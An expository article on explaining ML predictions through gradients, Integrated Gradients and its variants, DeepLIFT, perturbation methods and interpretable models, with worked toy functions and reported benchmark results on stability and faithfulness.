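# Robustness, efficiency and expressive power in gradient, perturbation and inherently interpretable explanations

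## Three ways to explain a prediction, and what is asked of them

Machine-learning models such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees make predictions using more arithmetic than any person can follow. An explanation shows, in terms a person can understand, what in the input a prediction was based on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two cases where people need explanations. A clinician may want to know whether a model's diagnosis is based on medically relevant evidence. A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must by law state its principal reasons, which is hard when the decision came from a black box, a model whose workings nobody can interpret.

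Researchers explain a model's predictions in three main ways. They examine its gradients, remove parts of the input and observe how the output changes, or build a model whose computation a person can read.

### Inputs, outputs and baselines

Let $f$ be a trained model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ an input with $d$ features, such as pixels, words or the columns of a patient's record. A model may have many outputs, but each explanation covers only one, so $f(x)$ stands for a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the score of one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and the class stays fixed as the input varies. An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $\phi_i$ measures how much feature $i$ contributed to that output.

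A feature's contribution is measured relative to a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. The baseline might be an all-black or heavily blurred image, or the average row of a table of numbers. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They used an all-zero image for handwritten digits, because the background of those images is zero, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. Many attribution methods also aim for completeness, which means that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

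The choice of baseline can change an attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Against the baseline $(0, 0)$, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and standard methods give each feature half the credit. Against the baseline $(1, 0)$, only the second feature has changed, so it receives all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong.

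A second small function will serve as a test case for all three approaches:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0).$$

Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a tiny neural network with two input features. Its one hidden unit computes $\max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and the output is 1 minus that value. The output is 1 when either or both features are 1, and 0 when both are 0, like an alarm wired to two smoke detectors.

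### The three approaches

The derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these derivatives into pictures for image classifiers. They reasoned that if a class score is linear, $w^\top x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near any particular image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore changes the score a lot. For colour images, they kept the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels, which leaves one number per pixel. The result is called a gradient map, or saliency map. Backpropagation, which is also used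 to train the network, computes all the derivatives in one pass from the output back to the input.

Perturbation methods need only the ability to run the model. The simplest covers one patch of a photograph with grey, measures how far the class score falls, and moves on to the next patch. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many parts at once. LIME divides an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out a random selection of them, and runs the model on the altered image. After many runs, it fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches were present, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. The fit gives more weight to samples closer to the original image and limits how many patches can have a non-zero coefficient.

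Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP method on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the user has chosen how to represent missing features, this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The attributions sum to the difference between the output and its value with no features present, an absent feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

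An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write as $E(f) = f$. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a model as "constrained in model form", and the constraint differs from field to field. The model may be a short list of if-then rules. One of Rudin's examples uses three rules about age and past crimes to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. An additive model sums separate functions, each of one or a few features, and a reader can plot each function. A network with a concept bottleneck first maps the input to concepts that people have named, then predicts from those concepts alone.

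The three-way comparison took shape over about five years. Gradient maps spread with image networks from 2013 on, although *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) had already defined an explanation as the local gradient of the class probability. LIME and SHAP then offered explanations for any model, and Rudin objected to explaining black boxes at all in high-stakes decisions. The categories can overlap. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that some inherently interpretable networks, such as the B-cos family, also use gradients as their explainer. Their explanations still don't count as post-hoc, a term for explanations of models trained without regard to being explained.

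### Stability, cost and faithfulness

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The vocabulary here is unsettled: Subhash and colleagues found that what one author calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. It helps to keep "robustness" for the model's predictions and "stability" for the explanation, since a model may hold its prediction steady while the explanation moves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the lack of stability by max-sensitivity:

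$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest difference between the explanation at an input $x$ and the explanation at any input $y$ within a radius $r$ of $x$. The radius should be small enough that a person would treat $x$ and $y$ as the same case. In practice, the points $y$ are sampled at random, so the estimate can fall below the true maximum but never above it. An older measure divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs. Yeh and colleagues preferred the plain maximum because that ratio can be infinite for the gradients of networks built from rectified linear units. These networks are piecewise linear, and their gradients jump at the boundaries between pieces, however close together the two inputs are. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded. A low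 value does not by itself show that an explanation is good, since an attribution that never changes scores zero.

The natural way to measure the computation an explanation needs is to count passes through the model. A forward pass computes the output for one input, and a backward pass computes derivatives, which takes computation of the same order. Once the model has made its prediction, a plain gradient map needs one backward pass, while a perturbation method needs another forward pass for every altered input. Running time is a poor measure because it also depends on the model and the machine. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one by Inception, an image network.

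Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to pin down. It means agreement between what an explanation says and how the model behaves under a stated set of interventions, and the definition is empty until someone states them. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, makes the choice explicit:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [\,f(x) - f(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator picks. The difference $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is how far the output falls when $I$ is subtracted from the input, and $I^\top\phi = \sum_i I_i \phi_i$ is the fall that the attribution implies. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$, the attribution $(3, 1)$ has zero infidelity whatever the changes. The attribution $(1, 3)$ implies that lowering $x_1$ by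 1 lowers the output by 1, but the output actually falls by 3, so the squared error for that change is 4.

Max-sensitivity and infidelity are easy to confuse because both involve changing the input. To measure max-sensitivity, the evaluator makes insignificant changes and recomputes the explanation after each. Infidelity uses changes that are meant to matter, and the evaluator reruns the model while keeping the explanation fixed.

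In the formula, $\phi_i$ is a rate, the change in output per unit change in feature $i$. Many attributions instead give the amount a feature contributes to the output relative to a baseline. For the linear model above, at the input $(2, 5)$ with baseline $x' = 0$, the rates are $(3, 1)$ and the contributions are $(6, 5)$. Yeh and colleagues call rates local attributions and contributions global attributions. They convert local attributions to global ones by multiplying by $x - x'$, and warn against comparing the two.

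They suggest several changes, each of which tests something different: the whole difference $x - x'$, the same difference for a subset of features, a baseline with random noise added, several baselines, or the removal of square patches from an image. If the only change is the whole difference $x - x'$, zero infidelity is equivalent to completeness, which fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Changes to subsets of features test that division. The best attribution therefore depends on the distribution of $I$.

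Yeh and colleagues tested whether attributions with low infidelity help people see what a classifier relies on. They trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at attributions and tried to tell which half the classifier had used. With three gradient-based attributions, whose infidelity lay between 0.35 and 0.55, they were right 47 to 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance. With an attribution fitted to minimise infidelity, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but the test rather favoured the measure, because the attribution was fitted using changes that removed the left or the right half, exactly the distinction the participants had to draw.

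Other measures of faithfulness exist, and they can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues compare infidelity with two measures for explanations that name a set of important features. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the named features remain, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the named features are deleted, and a larger fall is better. If an explanation of the two-feature function names only feature 1, and deleted features are set to 0, the output stays at 1 whether one keeps only feature 1 or deletes it. This is the best possible result for sufficiency and the worst possible for comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it states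 the comparisons behind it.

### Expressive power

An inherently interpretable model, read as a whole, passes all of these tests almost trivially. The explanation is the same at every input, requires no passes beyond the prediction itself, and cannot misdescribe the model because it is the model. Any drawback must therefore come from restrictions on $f$, which can limit expressive power, the range of input-output functions that a class of models can represent. For example, no additive model of the form $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$ can represent the two-feature function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. In an additive model, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds the same amount whatever the value of $x_2$, but in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ it adds 1 when $x_2$ is 0 and nothing when $x_2$ is 1. A model with an added term that depends on both features could represent this function.

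Stability and efficiency are properties of an explanation, so an explanation that is unstable or slow to compute does not change the model's predictions. Expressive power is a property of the model, and restricting the model can change its predictions.

The literature blurs this distinction by using "expressive" for explanations as well. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* lists expressive power among the properties of explanation methods, meaning the language or structure of the explanations a method can produce, such as rules, decision trees or weighted sums. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a query language for explaining classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, uses the term for the range of explanations a user can request. "Detail" is a better word for this. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro",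 and LIME's explanation has too little detail to show why. LIME can report only which patches of the picture mattered, and the sepia tone is in all of them, so no list of patches can convey the rule, even though the model can represent it.

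## Explaining by gradients, and what saturation hides

### What a gradient gives, and what it costs

Wherever a model is differentiable, the Taylor expansion behind gradient maps gives the effect of a small change $\delta$ to the input:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,\delta_i + \text{an error that shrinks faster than } \delta .$$

The $d$ derivatives are therefore the only list of $d$ numbers that describes the model's response to every sufficiently small change, including changes to many features together. In a network of rectified linear units, the error is zero as long as $x$ and $x+\delta$ lie in the same linear piece. A gradient also leaves the user few choices to make, since it requires no sampling or baseline.

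The gradient also takes little compute. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so estimating the gradient by nudging one feature at a time would take 150,529 forward passes, including one for the original image. Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass, because it starts from the single output and applies the chain rule layer by layer to find that output's derivatives.

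The network for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has a hidden unit $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and output $1 - h$. At the input $(0.2, 0.3)$, $h$ and the output are both 0.5. For each feature, backpropagation multiplies the output's derivative with respect to $h$, which is $-1$, by 1 because the hidden unit is active, and by the input weight of $-1$. The gradient is therefore 1 for both features, and raising either of them by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01.

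Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) turned the derivatives into a picture in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* by adding up the absolute derivatives of each pixel's three colour channels and brightening the pixel in proportion to the sum. Simonyan and colleagues had used the largest of the three instead. Because absolute values discard the sign, such a map shows where the score is sensitive but not whether brightening a pixel in the original image would raise or lower it.

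With zero as the baseline, multiplying each derivative by its input turns it from a rate into a contribution, $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. This method, gradient times input, is exact for a linear model without a constant term (bias). It also satisfies completeness in any network of rectified linear units without biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the output follows a straight line from zero to $f(x)$ and the products add up to $f(x)$. Sarpong and Commey note that in these networks gradient times input agrees with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of the output score back through the layers. Most networks have biases, however, which can make the output level off as the input moves from zero to $x$.

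### Saturation

The small network levels off in this way because its hidden unit has a bias of 1. At $(1, 1)$ the unit computes $\max(0, 1 - 2) = 0$. If $x_1$ falls by 0.1, the sum inside the unit moves from $-1$ to $-0.9$, the unit still returns 0, and the output stays at 1. The derivative is therefore 0 for feature 1, and likewise for feature 2, so gradient times input is also 0 for both. Yet changing only these two features from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ raises the output by 1.

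The gradient is correct here, because when both smoke detectors are at full reading, no small change to either would affect the alarm. But the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so reading it as an explanation of what produced the output is a mistake.

Smooth functions saturate too. An example is $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with a single feature and a baseline of 0. The output is 0.632 at $x = 0.2$ and 0.993 at $x = 1$, where the slope is only $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$. Gradient times input therefore attributes about 3 per cent of the rise to the feature, although the feature is responsible for all of it.

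Sundararajan and colleagues tested how common this is in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. They multiplied the brightness of every pixel by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and recorded the probability of the class that the network chose for the original image. The curve flattened as $\alpha$ grew for all 30 randomly chosen photographs, and for most of them it flattened by about $\alpha = 0.2$. Part of the flattening comes from converting scores into probabilities, which cannot rise above 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the derivative of a class probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. But Inception's scores before the conversion also flattened, as did the activations of its intermediate layers.

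One of the photographs shows a reflex camera, which Inception recognised with a probability of 0.994. The brightest pixels of the gradient map lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, and the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. The gradient map of the altered image still pointed mostly outside the camera. This is less surprising given that a gradient map shows only relative sizes. At full brightness nearly all the derivatives are tiny, and the brightest pixels mark the largest of them. When they computed the map for darker copies of the photograph, where the gradients were much larger, the camera stood out.

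A well-trained network can saturate even though training relies on gradients and stalls where they vanish. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the important features have large gradients early in training and saturate only after the network has learned them well. If so, the gradient is least informative about the features the network has learned best. They did not follow a network through training to check this hypothesis.

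Saturation also makes gradients unstable. If the input of the two-feature function moves from $(0.49, 0.49)$ to $(0.51, 0.51)$, the output rises by 0.02, from 0.98 to 1, while the gradient drops from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$. A step of length 0.028 therefore changes the explanation by $\sqrt{2}$, its entire length. Bringing the two points closer together would shrink the change in output but not the change in the gradient.

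In a smooth function the same drop spreads over a distance. How abrupt it is depends on the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves and is measured by second derivatives. Over a step of length $r$, the gradient can change by at most $r$ times the largest curvature along the way. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ the size of the second derivative is $25e^{-5x}$, which is 25 at $x = 0$ and 0.17 at $x = 1$. This gradient is therefore unstable where the output bends towards its ceiling, and stable but nearly zero once the output is near it. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, makes the gradient change less abruptly but doesn't restore what saturation hides.

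### Integrated Gradients

If the gradient at the input is too small because the output has already levelled off, one remedy is to collect gradients from the part of the input space where the output was still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues do this by moving from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adding up the gradients along the way. The points on the line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and the Integrated Gradients attribution of feature $i$ is

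$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

This is the average derivative along the line multiplied by the change in the feature, so the method resembles gradient times input with an averaged derivative.

Completeness follows in two steps. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

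$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$, so this sum equals $f(x) - f(x')$. A network of rectified linear units has kinks where the derivative does not exist, but the equality still holds as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points.

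In the two-feature example, the points on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ have the form $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The output is $2\alpha$ until $\alpha = 0.5$ and stays at 1 afterwards. The gradient is $(1,1)$ on the first half and $(0,0)$ on the second, so each feature receives $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the two attributions sum to the full rise of 1. The attributions are also stable near the point where the output saturates. Against the same baseline, each feature receives 0.49 at $(0.49, 0.49)$ and 0.50 at $(0.51, 0.51)$.

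A computer approximates the integral by a sum over $m$ points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Saturation makes a coarse sum inaccurate because most of the rise happens in a short stretch. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced points, each taken at the end of its interval, give 0.77 instead of 0.993, and 200 points give 0.98. By completeness, the total should equal $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can compare the two and add points until they agree.

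Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with plain gradients. They first blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels of each image, a tenth of the total, in batches of 100, and averaged the results over 150 images. The class probability fell further when the pixels were ranked by Integrated Gradients. They then used 100 images in which people had drawn a box around the object. Integrated Gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box than gradients did on 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. Neither test is conclusive. Blacking out pixels moves them to the baseline that Integrated Gradients used, which gives it an advantage, and creates images unlike any in training. The boxes show where a person would look, but a network may rely on the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the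 problems with unnatural images and backgrounds, and say they also judged the method by looking at many pictures.

A case from drug discovery is more telling because the attributions led to a verifiable fact about the model. The network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given target. Integrated Gradients assigned the same value, 0.0043, to several carbon atoms in one molecule, although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network had only one convolution layer, so it could not distinguish atoms of the same type that had the same number of bonds of each kind, whatever atoms those bonds led to. The network's accuracy was good, so testing accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem.

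Integrated Gradients can also lose information about how features interact. Suppose a different alarm sounds only when both detectors respond, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, its gradient is $(0,0)$ for the first half and $(1,1)$ for the second, so Integrated Gradients again gives each feature 0.5, the same explanation as for the alarm that needs only one detector. The plain gradient at $(1,1)$ distinguishes the two alarms, because it is $(1,1)$ for the alarm that needs both detectors and $(0,0)$ for the other. A gradient map is therefore still worth computing alongside a method that corrects for saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues list the inability to represent interactions as a limit of all methods that assign one number to each feature.

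### Finite differences inside the network

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, handles saturation without integrating along a path. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how much each unit's input and output differ between the two runs. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the two-feature network, the sum inside the hidden unit goes from 1 at the baseline to $-1$ at the input, a change of $-2$, and the unit's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of $-1$. The ratio is therefore $\tfrac12$, whereas the derivative was 0. Multiplying by the two weights of $-1$ gives each feature $\tfrac12$. This matches the Integrated Gradients result, and DeepLIFT computes it with two forward passes and one backward pass.

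A drawback of DeepLIFT is that its attributions can depend on how the network computes a function, not only on which function it computes. For non-negative inputs, $\max(0,\, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0,\, \max(0, x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ are always equal. At $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, DeepLIFT's ratios give attributions of $1.5$ and $-0.5$ for the first expression and $2$ and $-1$ for the second. Integrated Gradients gives $1.5$ and $-0.5$ for both, because it uses only derivatives of the function as a whole. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a particular network might accept an explanation that reflects its structure, but a lender could hardly give an applicant different reasons because an engineer had rewritten the same formula.

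### Noise from the saturated part of the path

Miglani and colleagues found that the part of the path where the output is almost flat often contributes more to an Integrated Gradients attribution than the part where the output rises. They cut the path at the point where the output had completed 90 per cent of its rise and computed the attribution of each part separately. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3 reached that point at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. Measured by the length of the attribution vector, the attribution from the remaining part was about 2.5 times as large as that from the first part. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8. When they moved the cut to 99 per cent, the attribution from the part after the cut was still about 1.6 times as large in Inception-v3.

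Completeness allows this because it fixes only the sum of the attributions. On the flat part they must add up to a tenth of the rise or less, but large positive and negative values can cancel. In the two-feature function the gradient vanishes on the flat part, but in these image networks its magnitude stays well above zero. There the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the path, so the output barely changes as the whole image brightens, even though changing single pixels would alter it.

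Miglani and colleagues proposed keeping only the part before the cut, which they call Left IG. To compare faithfulness, they replaced pixels with the baseline, first from highest-ranked to lowest and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates pixels that matter from pixels that don't. To measure stability, they divided Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity by the size of the attribution.

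| Network | Area, Left IG | Area, full path | Relative sensitivity, Left IG | Relative sensitivity, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.534 | 0.571 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.771 | 0.807 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.597 | 0.712 |

Left IG does modestly better in every row, by 11 to 17 per cent in area and 5 to 16 per cent in sensitivity. The sensitivities are still high. On average, the worst of ten small random changes to an image moved the Left IG attribution by more than half its own length. Leaving out the saturated part removes some of the instability, but most of it remains.

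*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) replaces the cut with a weight that varies along the path. It multiplies each gradient by $g'(\alpha)$, the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. It also places more sample points where the output changes quickly, and Walker and colleagues report that 50 such points produce maps as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. They also report that on ImageNet the method beat Integrated Gradients, Left IG and two methods with curved paths in tests that add or delete pixels in order of rank.

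The weighting breaks completeness, which Walker and colleagues list as a property of the method for functions that never decrease. The two-feature function never decreases, but the method assigns 1 to each feature, a total of 2, when the output rises by only 1. In general the attributions add up to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$, which differs from $f(x) - f(x')$ except in special cases. Doubling the model's output would quadruple the attributions. A user who only wants to rank pixels can ignore this, but the attributions no longer measure shares of the output.

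The assumption behind both remedies, that gradients from a flat stretch are noise, can also be wrong. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, the output stays at 0 along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients correctly assigns $1$ and $-1$, since resetting either feature alone to 0 would change the output by 1. Weighting by the output's slope assigns 0 to both. The output can be flat because the features have stopped mattering or because their effects cancel, and a user cannot tell which from the output curve alone. The case for discarding the flat stretch in image networks therefore depends on the deletion tests.

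### The choice of baseline and path

Even when the integral is exact, the attributions depend on where the path starts (the baseline) and which route it takes to the input. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ equals 3 at the input $(3,3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always greater than $x_2 - 1$, so the gradient is $(1,0)$ throughout and the attributions are $(3,0)$.

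If we keep the baseline but change the path so that $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3 before $x_1$ changes, the output rises to 2 with $x_2$ and then to 3 with $x_1$, which gives attributions of $(1, 2)$. Raising $x_1$ first gives $(3, 0)$ again. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values, $(2, 1)$. A straight line from the baseline $(0, 2)$, where the output is 1, gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, because feature 2 determines the output for the first half of the path and feature 1 for the second. All of these attributions satisfy completeness for their own baselines.

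The straight line corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method in economics, which divides the cost of a project among participants according to their demands. The line raises all features in proportion, so it doesn't favour any order of changing them. But nothing in the model makes this path preferable to others, and the images along it are darkened copies of a photograph, which may not have been in the network's training data.

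The baseline causes a more visible problem. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so with an all-black baseline a black pixel can never receive any attribution. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, show a Doberman whose black coat drops out of the map for this reason, while the white background receives attribution. A white baseline moves the blind spot to white pixels. Averaging over several baselines helps, at the cost of more gradients and an answer that mixes several comparisons. Zhuo and Ge find no consensus on the best choice and compare the main proposals:

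| Method | Path | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Straight line | Usually all zeros |
| Expected IG | Straight line | Examples from the training data |
| XRAI | Straight line | A black and a white image |
| Blur IG | Progressively less blurred images | A blurred copy of the input |
| Guided IG | Moves the features with the smallest derivatives first | Usually all zeros |
| IG² | Found by gradient descent | End point of the descent |

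Their method, IG², builds the path and baseline from the model and the input. It starts with a reference example from a different class, such as a photograph of another kind of object. It then changes the original image in small steps that bring the network's internal representation of it closer to that of the reference. The final image becomes the baseline, and the sequence of images becomes the path along which IG² integrates as usual. Because each step is chosen to change the network's representation, the path leaves the saturated region quickly. The search adds a gradient computation for every step.

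Zhuo and Ge report that IG² produces better attributions than earlier methods on photographs, handwritten digits, questions in text and defects on silicon wafers. Users no longer choose a baseline, but they must choose a reference example, a step size and the layer whose representation the method uses. The reference at least has a plain meaning, since it is the alternative that the explanation contrasts with the prediction. Asking why the model predicted a Doberman and not a cat is clearer than asking why it predicted a Doberman and not a black rectangle.

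### Flat paths and second derivatives

Integrated Gradients can also miss a feature's influence when the output is flat along the whole path. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, consider $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input $(0,0)$ with baseline $(-1,-1)$. The output and the gradient are 0 along the line between these points, so both the gradient map and Integrated Gradients assign 0 to each feature, even though raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. They conclude that methods based on first derivatives overlook influence in flat regions, and that second derivatives should supplement them.

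The example shows only that zero attribution does not prove a feature could never matter. Zero is a correct answer for an attribution that divides up the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, because the two outputs are the same. Second derivatives don't solve the problem, because they are also 0 on a flat piece. Using a smooth version of the function, $\log(1 + e^{z})$ with $z = x_1 + x_2 - 2$, doesn't help either, because at $z = -5$ the first and second derivatives with respect to $z$ are both about 0.007. Only a change large enough to leave the flat region would reveal the feature's influence.

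HETA itself includes such a change, so the method is stronger than this argument for it. It explains language models that predict a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each earlier token $i$ it computes

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ by default. The factor $M_i$ estimates how much information flows from token $i$ to the predicted position through the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between positions. The term $S_i$ measures curvature, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability of the predicted token. That matrix is far too large to compute in full, so HETA estimates the size of each token's block by multiplying it with random vectors. The term $I_i$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift when the user masks token $i$. All three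 quantities are non-negative, so HETA cannot show that a token counted against the prediction, and the attributions need not add up to anything.

HETA's reported gains depend heavily on the measure. Pramanik and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using texts with distracting sentences between related words. HETA scored 10.3 on a measure of how far the output shifts when the evaluator disturbs tokens according to their attributions, while the best competing method scored 2.05. On a standard deletion test with the same model and texts, HETA scored 0.60, the runner-up 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. The headline score for a new set of test questions is harder to use. It is the share of attribution on relevant text minus the share on irrelevant text, so it cannot exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report values between 4.25 and 5.10.

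A more informative test replaced the contributions of individual tokens inside the network with those from a reference run and measured how much the probability of the correct token fell. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated with these effects at 0.78, compared with 0.41 for plain gradients. Removing the attention factor $M_i$ lowered HETA's correlation to 0.53, which means much of its advantage comes from a component unrelated to curvature.

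Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Pramanik and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the results over four language models. In one test they planted evidence in the network's middle layers and checked whether at least one of the five highest-ranked tokens belonged to it. Full HETA succeeded in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent without the Hessian, 73 per cent without masking and 70 per cent without the attention factor, so removing the Hessian did the least damage. The Hessian was also the least stable component when used alone. Under small random changes to the input, its attributions varied about four times as much as those from masking alone (0.087 against 0.022), while full HETA was close to masking at 0.025. Second derivatives that change sharply between neighbouring inputs could explain the Hessian's instability.

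HETA also loses the speed that made gradients attractive. Pramanik and colleagues report 1,230 seconds on GPT-J for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, and 580 seconds with approximations that lose a little faithfulness. Even the higher figure looks too low for the formula. The masking term alone requires a forward pass for each earlier token, about 2,000 per text, and 1.23 seconds per text would leave less than a millisecond for each pass. The timed version probably did less computation than the formula requires.

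## Explaining by removing parts of the input

One term in HETA needs no derivatives: it masks a token and runs the model again. Perturbation methods build whole explanations this way.

### The case for making the change

The argument for these methods starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and attributes any difference in outcome to that respect. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods apply this rule to models by comparing the output with and without part of the input. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, value the directness of the result, since each change to the input maps onto an observed change in the output.

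Removal also detects large changes that a gradient misses. For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, gradient times input attributed about 3 per cent of the rise in output to the feature. Resetting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, so removal attributes the whole rise to the feature.

Because perturbation methods need only a model's outputs, they also work where gradients are uninformative or unavailable. A random forest's output is constant between the thresholds in its trees, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An outside auditor may have no access to a model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues add that such methods will work on classifiers not yet invented, and that users can compare very different models because the explanations have the same form. Two networks that compute the same function also get the same explanation under the same removals, which DeepLIFT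 cannot guarantee.

### Occlusion and its blind spot

Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether an image classifier recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face with a grey square sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

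Another of their photographs, of a car, shows how removing parts of the input can reveal what the strongest internal activity would miss. The most active feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to a wheel. These are single illustrations and do not show how often the strongest activity and the greatest sensitivity fall on different parts of an image.

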